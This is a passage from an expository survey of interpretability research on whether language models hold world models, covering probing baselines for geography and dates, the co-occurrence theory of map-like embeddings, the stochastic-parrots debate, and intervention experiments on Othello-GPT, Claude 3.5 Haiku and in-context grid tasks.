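Barenholtz's second comparison avoids this problem. Wikipedia2Vec, a method for computing static embeddings, gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, which it trains to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles connected to it. The vector for a town does not depend on how anyone spells the town's name, and two towns called Springfield have different vectors. For places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

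| What the probe reads | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death: R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
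| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia, a smaller language model, on coordinates, and Llama-2-7B on year of death. If we use the vectors' coordinate score of 0.79 as the floor in Garg's formula, U for Llama-2-7B's coordinates falls to about 0.5, so the choice of floor matters a great deal. The first floor is suited to testing whether the model adds anything to spelling, and the article vectors to testing whether it adds anything to word associations.

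The article vectors had two advantages, however. Each one already corresponds to a specific place or person, whereas a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists of places and people. The article vectors match Pythia's R² for coordinates, but their median error is twice as large. R² depends mostly on the biggest errors, so probes with similar R² can differ greatly in how precisely they locate a typical place.

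### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz next examined what the language models' advantage consists of. Guessing that every place is at the average location of the places in its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than the probe of Llama-2-7B. A high R² for the whole world can therefore come from sorting places into countries, without knowledge of where they are within each country.

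This seems to be largely what happened. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's actual country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. For time, knowing only the century of someone's death is enough for an R² of almost exactly 1, because the data cover nearly 2,800 years. Within a century, no probe put people in order with a correlation above 0.12 on the full test set. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' extra accuracy is mostly coarse sorting, which richer word associations should also improve.

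But one of Barenholtz's own tests suggests that Llama-2 contains more of a map than this implies. Nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries, so ordering places correctly within a country would barely have improved the original probe's score. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear model could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, its predictions had correlations of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 has some information about location within countries that those vectors do not explain. The same test found almost no such information for dates, where the correlation within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

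Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Every probe then did worse than always guessing the average. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark had left out one country at a time and got better results, but a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, which a missing continent may not.

Associations between words explain some results on other subjects too. Other researchers had decoded pain and emotions from language models. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors could rank a sentence about a painful situation above one about something else 85 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 percent for the language models. For stories in which a character feels one of twelve emotions, the vectors identified the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing.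 A language model wrote the stories under instructions never to name the emotion, but a story about grief shares many words with other stories about grief even if the word "grief" never appears.

### Why word statistics contain maps

It may seem surprising that counting which words appear together should produce anything like a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start from the assumption that how often two place names or dates occur together depends on how far apart they are in space or time:

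P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j).

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j appear near each other, and C is a function of distance. For example, suppose "March" and "April" each appear in 1 percent of passages. If they were independent, they would appear together in one passage in 10,000. If they appear together in three passages in 10,000 instead, C is 3 for a distance of one month. By assumption, C is also 3 for October and November, and lower for months that are further apart. Karkada and colleagues found that this assumption describes real text well.

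Training a static embedding makes two words' vectors similar to the extent that the words appear together more often than chance would predict. The usual measure of this is

ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ],

which under the assumption is just ln C. The similarity between two vectors then depends only on the distance between the things the words refer to. This is enough to produce a map, for the same reason that you could redraw a map of France from a table of the distances between its cities, apart from not knowing which way up it goes or whether it is a mirror image.

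For the months, Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors follow waves over the course of the year. The two slowest waves give month number t the coordinates

( cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12) ),

which puts the months in a circle, with January next to February and opposite July. Faster waves add ripples to the circle. For historical years, which do not repeat, the result is an open curve instead. A weighted sum of enough waves can come close to a straight line, which is why a linear probe can read off a year or a latitude. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also in the activations of large language models. For the 48 adjoining US states, patterns that they calculated from distances alone resembled the main patterns in both.

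The theory also suggests why the probes failed on missing continents. A sum of waves that approximates a straight line across Africa, Asia and Europe may be far from that line in the Americas. A model could therefore have a good map in its own coordinates, even if a linear probe can't convert them into longitudes outside the area the probe was trained on. The probe's failure to extrapolate doesn't show that the model has no map.

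One might suspect that the circle of months comes from lists such as "January, February, March". To check, Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between one month and another from the Wikipedia statistics. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The reason is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year tᵢ:

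P(i, given time of year t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and falls off on either side. The time of year is then a hidden variable that affects thousands of words at once, so deleting the links between twelve of them makes little difference. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words like "one" and "seventeen", which are equally common all year round, were not.

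The proofs apply to static embeddings, not to Transformers, which can also use context. For example, "May" is both a month and a common verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months in a language model becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory may explain the basic shape of a language model's map but not how the model refines it.

### Surface statistics or the structure of the world

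One could take these results to mean that language models have only surface statistics. Static embeddings record only which words appear near each other, yet much of the same geographical and historical information can be decoded from them, so we may not need to suppose that language models contain anything different in kind. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) accepts a similar view but doesn't treat it as a criticism. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that a language is the totality of its texts and that frequency is its organizing principle. On this view, models do well at modeling language, and they make factual mistakes because language is all they model.

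Alternatively, surface statistics may reflect the structure of the world. "Ski" and "December" appear together because there is snow in December where most of the writers live. The names of neighbouring towns appear together because people travel and trade between them. If so, a model that learns these statistics is also learning some geography. The protein model ESM-2 similarly learned about the shapes of proteins from amino acid sequences alone.

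The second reading seems right for stable facts such as where cities are. Karkada and colleagues' deletion test is good evidence for it, because a hidden variable shared by many words explains the surviving circle better than any particular set of word pairs does. The test also gives some support to the extra premise that the no-miracles argument needs for language models. That premise is that a model which captures the regularities of text well probably does so partly by capturing what the text is about. For cities and months, some of those regularities are an imprecise record of the world.

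This makes it harder to find out how often models succeed without a representation. Static embeddings are a suitable baseline only if they have no map. If they contain a rough one, their success at a geographical task shows that a system can acquire a quasi-representation with very little computation and none of the processing that a Transformer does, so it isn't an example of success without one. Probing cannot determine whether anything in either system uses the map.

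Places that are close in text are not always close on the map. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to the names of eastern and western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities. British spelling helps to locate India and Australia, but it would put Jamaica too far east. Barenholtz recommends testing models on places whose locations differ from what their associations suggest. French Guiana might be a good test, because it uses the euro and has French institutions but lies between Suriname and Brazil. If a model's activations put it firmly in South America while word associations put it closer to Europe, that would be evidence that the model has more than a collection of associations.

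The contrast between surface statistics and tracking the world is real, however, for facts that change within a text. Consider two sentences:

- Mary dropped the football and went to the kitchen.
- Mary went to the kitchen and dropped the football.

The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so their static vectors have the same average, but the football is in the kitchen only in the second. A fixed vector can encode the location of Paris, which doesn't change, but not the current location of the football, which depends on what has happened in this particular story. A rule about word order could handle these two sentences, but it would need more and more exceptions as people pass the football around, leave it behind and come back for it. Decoding the locations of cities from a model, however accurately, therefore tells us little about whether it can keep track of a story.

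### The "stochastic parrots" charge

The best-known claim that language models have only surface statistics comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language model has no access to meaning because its training data are only linguistic form, the same point Bender and Koller make with their octopus. They add that the model generates text without any intention to communicate and without drawing on any picture of the world or of what its readers are thinking. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender repeats the paper's definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". She also describes language models as systems that closely model which bits of words tend to occur together.

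The charge that language models are stochastic parrots combines two claims, that they rely on how words combine and that they lack a model of the world. The co-occurrence theory shows that the second does not follow from the first. A system that learned only which words appear together would still arrange the months in a circle and the American states roughly as they are on a map. If an internal structure that matches geography counts as a model of the world, even a very modest one, a stochastic parrot can have one.

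Decoding results do not refute the charge either. Static embeddings pass many of the same tests, and few people would say that a table with 300 numbers for each word understands anything. Decoding a map of cities from a model also does not show that the model intends to communicate, and Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of what speakers intend. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes are evidence against the weakest of the claims in dispute, that language models contain nothing that corresponds to the world.

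The evidence available in 2021 also came from much weaker models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues pointed to experiments in which researchers removed spurious cues from the test data and concluded that systems such as BERT, a language model from 2018, had relied on those cues rather than understanding language. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models which write out their reasoning no longer fit the "stochastic parrot" metaphor because, unlike parrots, they gain information from their own words. It accepts that even advanced models lack a firm connection to the truth. Models' proofs of previously open mathematical problems are also hard to explain as words stitched together haphazardly.

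In linguistics, Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics about strings of words are not enough to characterize a language. Critics apply this argument to today's models as though they were n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that neural networks can in principle implement rich rules far removed from surface statistics. This defeats the claim that training on strings prevents a network from learning anything deeper. But it doesn't show that a particular language model has learned such rules, and learning rules of grammar is not the same as having a model of the things sentences describe, such as cats and cities.

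*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) states the opposing view more precisely as the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", that which tokens occur together, surface patterns of syntax "and similar symbolic patterns" can ultimately explain a model's behaviour. The paper tests models on tasks resembling made-up languages and interprets the results as evidence that the models use abstractions based on meaning. How much any such test can show depends on which patterns the hypothesis includes. If it includes every regularity in text, however long and complicated, then even a model that tracked the football perfectly through a whole novel would be a stochastic parrot, because it learned to do so from such regularities. A narrower version that includes only which words tend to appear near each other predicts that models should fail when the same words in a different order describe a different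 situation.

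## Whether models use the information that can be decoded from them

A probe can recover information that a network never uses. Similarly, you could estimate a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the engine would not move the speedometer needle, while changing the signal from the wheels would. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers can perform an intervention, which means changing the activations that seem to encode some property. They then let the network finish its computation and check whether the output changes as it should if those activations represent the property.

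### Erasing information and replacing it

Some interventions give stronger evidence than others that a model uses the information. When Chen and colleagues disturbed models' representations of Tokyo's coordinates, the models got worse at naming the country Tokyo is in, but damaging them in other ways could have had the same effect. Researchers can partly rule this out by erasing an equal amount of unrelated information and checking that performance drops less.

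Replacing information gives stronger evidence that a model uses it than erasing it does. Suppose a model answers that the cat is on the sofa, and researchers change only the activations that seem to encode the cat's location, so that they now encode the table. If the model then answers "table", and the same method works for other stories and furniture, luck is a poor explanation, because mere damage could have produced any of thousands of words. This is in effect a no-miracles argument for the researchers' hypothesis about the activations, since it correctly predicted answers that nobody had yet observed.

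Replacing activations also tests whether they can be inaccurate. The cat is still on the sofa in the story, so a model that answers "table" after the edit is making the mistake the edit should cause.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may keep a copy of the information elsewhere, or later layers may restore what the researchers removed. Edits can also produce activations that never occur normally, and the network's response to them may not reflect how it usually works.

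### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

The best-known interventions of this kind are on a small network that learned the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. Later moves can therefore change a disc's colour long after it was placed.

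In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data includes no description of the board, of which squares are adjacent (such as B4 and C4), or of the discs' colours.

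They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. On games outside the training data, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the second version's 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Garg later tested the published network on 1,000 new random games, and its top prediction was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions.

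Memorization cannot explain why the network so rarely predicts illegal moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time. Since legality depends on the board, the no-miracles argument would lead us to expect that something inside the network keeps track of it.

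"Emergent World Representations" used probes to classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty from the activations of a network trained on Othello games. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than their 26.7 percent error rate on a network with random parameters. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time on the trained network and about 25 percent on the random one.

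The result for the random network shows that the flexible probe can't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. But training might have made the record easier for the probe to use without producing a board in the network. In that case, only the probe would have computed the board. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility, which interventions can test.

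### Editing the board

Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to change the colour of one disc at a time. They adjusted the activations step by step, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts parameters in training, until the flexible probe's output matched the new board. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves. Those activations still matched the old board, so the later layers could undo the change. So they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

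To score an edit, they counted the N legal moves on the new board and took the network's N most probable moves. The number of errors is the number of illegal moves among these plus the number of legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counts twice. They tried 1,000 edits that led to positions possible in a real game. The network's predictions for the new board averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, so the predictions with the edit were completely correct for at least 94 percent of the boards.

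Another 1,000 edits led to positions that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the edits cannot have worked by triggering the network's stored response to a familiar position.

These results also answer the objection that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board. Each edit was designed only to change the probe's output, without regard to the network's moves. If the probe had worked out the board from information that the network doesn't use, there would be no reason to expect these edits to make the network predict the legal moves of the new board.

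The edited board is also inaccurate. The record of the game implies that a certain disc is white, but the activations encode it as black, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if it were black. So the network's success at predicting legal moves in the real game depends on the accuracy of the board in its activations. This comes close to meeting both of Williams's tests, causal sensitivity and success relevance.

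### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes failed because they classified each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, while linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75 percent in the paper's comparison.

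"My" discs are black when black is about to move and white when white is. Whether a disc is black therefore depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. A weighted sum cannot combine these two facts, because each reverses what the other implies, so a linear probe for black and white fails even though the activations contain the information needed to tell them apart.

With the right categories, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by simple addition:

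new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square),

where α sets the size of the change. They made this change at several layers. When they changed a disc's colour, the average number of errors was 0.10, about the same as with the more complicated method. When they removed a disc from the board altogether, it was 0.02. The network's unedited predictions had about 2.7 errors in both cases.

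The linear code strengthens the case for a representation, because a weighted sum is too simple to compute the effects of sixty moves. It also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence against a representation. Linear probes for black and white failed because the network used categories less obvious to a human observer, and anyone who had stopped there might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board.

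Using one probe for each square misses some of the structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and reports that the directions for different squares share structure.

### A board on which no disc is ever flipped

Part of the board is easy to decode because it can be read almost directly from the moves. The list of moves shows which squares players have used, and because the players mostly take turns, it also indicates who placed each disc. Only the flips are hard to track. Garg therefore computed a floor for Othello from a description of the moves that records who placed each disc and how long ago, but ignores every flip.

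This floor is high. A model trained on the description, without access to the network, classified about 80 percent of squares correctly, compared with 46 percent by chance. Empty squares account for much of this. On occupied squares alone, it was right about 64 percent of the time. The ceiling is exactly 100 percent, because the moves and the rules together determine the board. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that each probe recovered was:

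| Categories | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Share recovered | Flexible probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The original linear probe was less accurate than assuming that no disc ever changes colour, so its 74 percent accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the game. By the same comparison, the flexible probe for black and white keeps less than half of its apparent success. Garg trained that probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the 2022 experiment, which probably explains why it did worse here. But when the categories are "mine" and "yours", a linear probe recovers 92 percent of what the flips add, so the network evidently computes their effects.

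Garg notes that approximating the flips with rules of thumb would raise the baseline, so the probe would exceed it by less. This matters because the network itself may track the flips with something like rules of thumb.

### How the network computes the board

The easiest part of tracking the board is finding the empty squares. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer copies information from earlier positions in the move list about which squares players have used. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8 percent of the time before this step and 98.9 percent after it. Some parts of the attention mechanism read only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's, which fits the model's encoding of pieces as "mine" and "yours".

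The network also encodes which discs the latest move has flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this information for one flipped disc, the network tended to predict moves as though the disc had kept its old colour. Measured against the legal moves on that unflipped board, its predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the intervention.

In 2024, researchers who were trying to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each of which deals with a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of such rules, though they could not exclude that the network has also learned a single concise algorithm. The network can't start with the opening board and apply the flips move by move in a single pass, because a game can last for 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

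*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules of this sort. Each rule covers one square and one direction, and applies when a certain number of "mine" discs lie in that direction before a "yours" square. The "mine" discs are the ones to flip. A person playing Othello applies one rule for flipping discs everywhere, whereas the network seems to have learned many special cases of it.

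Unlike the "bag of tricks" that Ned Block imagined as a substitute for intelligence, the local rules in Othello-GPT contribute to a single description of the board, which the network uses to predict moves. A description can be an accurate representation even if an inelegant process produced it. The local rules do cast doubt on the stronger claim that the network has learned how Othello works in general, because they might fail in positions that are rare in training, even if they handle ordinary games almost perfectly.

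The network also uses information other than the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, which should not happen if the network always worked out the board first. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler method can often find the legal moves without the full board. The probes' accuracy also declines towards the end. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network may use a shortcut in its early layers and correct the result with the board in later ones.

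Someone who used the no-miracles argument to infer from Othello-GPT's success that it tracks the board would have been right. But its tracking of the board does not explain every prediction, and a high rate of legal moves would not have revealed this.

### How much of this carries over to other networks?

The result holds in more than one network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes work that found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer Transformers, and a stronger one in deeper Transformers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned both the game and the layout of the board, with up to 99 percent accuracy at what they call "unsupervised grounding", and that different models learned very similar features of the board.

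Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the original experiments, and it is stronger evidence that training on Othello moves reliably leads to a representation of the board. But agreement among models does not show that each model uses what it encodes. The edits are still the best evidence for that. All seven models also learned from the same kind of data, so their agreement is evidence about Othello more than about language.

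### Which claim does Othello support?

Evidence from Othello-GPT mainly supports the two weakest of the four claims about representing a domain. Probes show that the board state can be decoded from the network's activations, and experiments that edit those activations provide unusually strong evidence that the network uses this information.

The experiments provide little evidence that Othello-GPT reuses its representation of the board across tasks, because it has only one task. It uses the same representation for many different moves, but only to determine whether they are legal. Transfer tests, in which a network has to learn something new about the board, are a better way to check for reuse.

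The evidence about rules of change is mixed. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines games of this kind by a starting board, an update rule U and a validation rule V:

next board = U(move, current board)

legal moves = V(current board).

The edits show that some part of the network performs the function of V, since the network gives the right legal moves for boards it has never encountered. The network must also perform much of the function of U, or it could not get the flips right. But researchers have found local rules that together approximate U in the positions they tested, which is weaker than implementing the update rule itself.

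Othello is also an unusually favourable case for the hypothesis that a predictor tracks the world. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves and the fixed rules together determine the board at every point in the game. A story about a cat, by contrast, leaves out most of what happens in the house and would fit several arrangements of the furniture.

In the random games, moreover, only the rules about which moves are legal help a model predict the next move, since there is no strategy, style or quotation to learn. To predict a sentence, a model can use grammar, genre, common phrases and much else besides the situation the sentence describes, so training puts less pressure on it to track that situation.

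A comparison of two networks suggests how much these conditions matter. The network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games had far fewer examples than the one trained on random games, and the players chose their moves to win. Even the flexible probe was wrong on at least 9.4 percent of squares for the championship network, compared with 1.7 percent for the other.

The other detail is that the list of moves leaves out passes, which players must make when they have no legal move. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 98.67 percent of the time after a pass. This is still very good, but the error rate is more than twenty times the overall rate. Omissions like this are everywhere in ordinary text, and a single one makes the task noticeably harder.

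Othello-GPT therefore refutes the general claim that a network trained only to predict sequences cannot learn to represent the world underlying them. It is much weaker evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn to represent things such as cats and cities.

### Texas and the capital of California

Researchers have also replaced information inside large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have reached the correct answer, "Austin", through a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin. It could also have worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

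To find out, they used a second network to break the activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognizable thing. One group of features responded to Texas. When they replaced these with the features that were active for a similar question about a city in California, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

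The experiment on Tokyo lacked this kind of evidence. General damage to the model's knowledge of geography would not make it replace "Austin" with the capital of whichever place the researchers had chosen. The features for Texas evidently provide the input to a later step that finds capitals, and this step also works for other places.

However, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path through Texas. As in Othello-GPT, a correct answer may come partly from an intermediate representation and partly from a shortcut.

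The experiment also doesn't show what the features represent. A model that had learned only how texts use the names "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" could go through the same two steps. The same study found features for a rhyming word that the model planned to use at the end of a line of verse. These features clearly concern the text, and changing them made the model write a different line. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a state, but we need further evidence to show that the state represents Texas and not just the way people write about it.

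It is also hard to say how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful cases show that two-step reasoning sometimes happens inside a language model, but they don't show how often.

### A grid that models encode but often fail to use

Facts about Texas are in the training data, so a model could have learned how to use them during training. Information that first appears in a prompt is a harder test. In 2025, Park and colleagues showed that language models can encode the layout of an invented grid from examples in the prompt alone. They assigned an ordinary word to each position on a grid and gave models a random walk, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. When the walk was long enough, the activations for words in neighbouring positions became similar,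 and the overall arrangement of the activations came to resemble the grid.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use this layout. They tested three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The words were on grids or straight lines of 16 or 25 positions. To measure how well a model had encoded the layout, they computed the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the distance separating the words' activations and the number of steps separating the words in the layout.

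In one experiment, the models only had to give a word that could come next in the walk. They usually succeeded when the walk formed the beginning of their own response and they had to continue it. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate response, although only a few formatting tokens lay between the walk and the answer. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the case where the models did worse.

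Even when models succeeded, they may not have used the layout. A 4-by-4 grid has only 24 pairs of neighbours, so a walk of a few hundred words contains most of them several times. A model can continue the walk by repeating a pair it has already seen. The layout in the activations might then be a by-product of which words occurred together, much like the map in static word embeddings.

The other experiment made copying harder. After the walk, the models were given pairs of words that followed a rule. For example, the second word might be two places below the first on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in a pair are never next to each other in the walk, so the model has to use the layout or find some other way to combine neighbouring pairs. Lepori and colleagues ran 1,000 different assignments of words to positions for each condition.

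The models did best on the 4-by-4 grid, where they got about 40 percent of answers correct. This is far above guessing among 16 words, so they had some ability to do the task. They also got about 40 percent on this grid when the rule was to move only one place down, but that is not much better than the 33 percent they would get by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one.

When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of each word explicitly, accuracy rose substantially, and some models got more than 75 percent on the 4-by-4 grid. This suggests that the models could work out the rule from the examples. When the words appeared again in the example pairs, their activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. The models had apparently encoded the layout during the walk without making it available in the example pairs, where they needed it.

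Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" for a task if it can be decoded but has no causal effect on the response. Under the stricter definition of representation, which requires use, an inert state would not represent the grid for that task. Under either definition, a good probe result can mislead. Someone who looked only at the activations in this experiment would wrongly expect the models to find their way around the grid.

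Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. These models did better than the smaller ones on straight lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they understood the rule. The researchers could not inspect these models' activations, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind the walk. The Gemini models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. All four were leading models in 2025, but stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

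### Can demonstrations get models to use the grid?

A model that fails to use a layout may lack the ability, or the prompt may not bring it out. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed fruit names on a grid, gave the model a random walk of 48 to 80 names, and asked for the fruit two steps to the right. Since a grid can be rotated or reflected, they used example pairs to specify which direction was "right", as in the earlier study.

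Their new step was to put complete worked examples before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer, and assigned the fruits to different positions. The model therefore could not copy the layout and could learn only what sort of problem it had to solve. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three demonstrations with the same assignment of words each time, and their model still did poorly.

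Matsutani and colleagues mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used five layouts, including a triangular grid and one whose edges join up, and asked 300 questions about each. With up to 32 demonstrations, all of these models improved on every layout, and the first few demonstrations produced the largest gains. Across the study, they found improvements in nine models from seven families.

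The models did not improve because they encoded the layout better. To measure the encoding, Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to give each fruit a position z in a space of two dimensions, or four for the grid with joined edges. The probe then predicted whether fruits u and v were neighbours from the distance between their positions:

P(u and v are neighbours) = σ( β − ‖z_u − z_v‖² ),

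where σ turns any number into a probability and β is a threshold that the probe learns. The probe identified neighbours about as well without demonstrations as with 32 of them.

The demonstrations changed where in the activations the layout was. A probe trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations did badly on prompts without them, and vice versa. With demonstrations, the models' attention also shifted from the example pairs towards the walk, and their representations of the fruits in the example pairs became arranged more like the grid. This last change is the reverse of what Lepori and colleagues had found in the models that failed.

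To test whether the models used the layout, they erased it. At every layer, they replaced the part of each fruit's activations that encoded its position with the average for all the fruits:

new h = h − Π(h − average h),

where h is the fruit's activations and Π picks out the directions that the probe had found. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe used only two directions out of 2,560 for most layouts, and a single erasure could easily leave copies elsewhere. They therefore trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure, for 20 rounds in the main experiment. As a control, they erased the same number of unrelated directions, with changes of the same size.

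Erasing the layout lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing unrelated directions did, and this difference was larger with demonstrations than without. So the demonstrations seem to have made the models rely more on the layout they had already encoded. A probe may therefore succeed on the same model in two prompts even though the model uses the decoded information in one and makes little use of it in the other.

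The two studies are compatible, since the later one also found that models performed poorly without demonstrations. Its main finding weakens only the most pessimistic reading of the first study, that models generally can't use layouts they learn from a prompt. It also suggests that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, since a few examples may be enough for the same model to succeed.

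But greater use of the layout explains only part of the improvement. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations can also teach shortcuts. In this task, for example, no two starting fruits lead to the same answer, so a model can narrow its choice by eliminating fruits that were already answers in the example pairs. Demonstrations helped even when they came from a grid of a different shape, which suggests that the model partly learned how the task works in general.

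The control of erasing unrelated directions shows that the damage does not depend only on how much is erased, but erasing other information relevant to the task might do as much damage as erasing the layout. A better test would be to swap the encoded positions of the apple and the lime. If the model's answers changed to match, this would be the same kind of evidence as the edits to Othello boards and the replacement of Texas by California.

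## Accurate prediction without the expected world model

Othello-GPT's high rate of legal moves suggested that it tracked the board, and interventions showed that it did. Other small networks predict just as well, but researchers who looked inside them found only parts of the world model they expected, or a different one. A network's predictive success may therefore show that it has captured something about its domain without showing what it has captured.

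### A taxi network and its map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on directions for driving around Manhattan, without giving them a map. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections with 9,846 connections between them. Each training sequence named a starting point and a destination based on records of taxi rides, then listed the compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast", that led from one to the other.

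One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the distances to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. On journeys not in the training data, 96 to 99 percent of the routes they produced were drivable, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Each network's top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and a linear probe could usually identify the intersection the car had reached.

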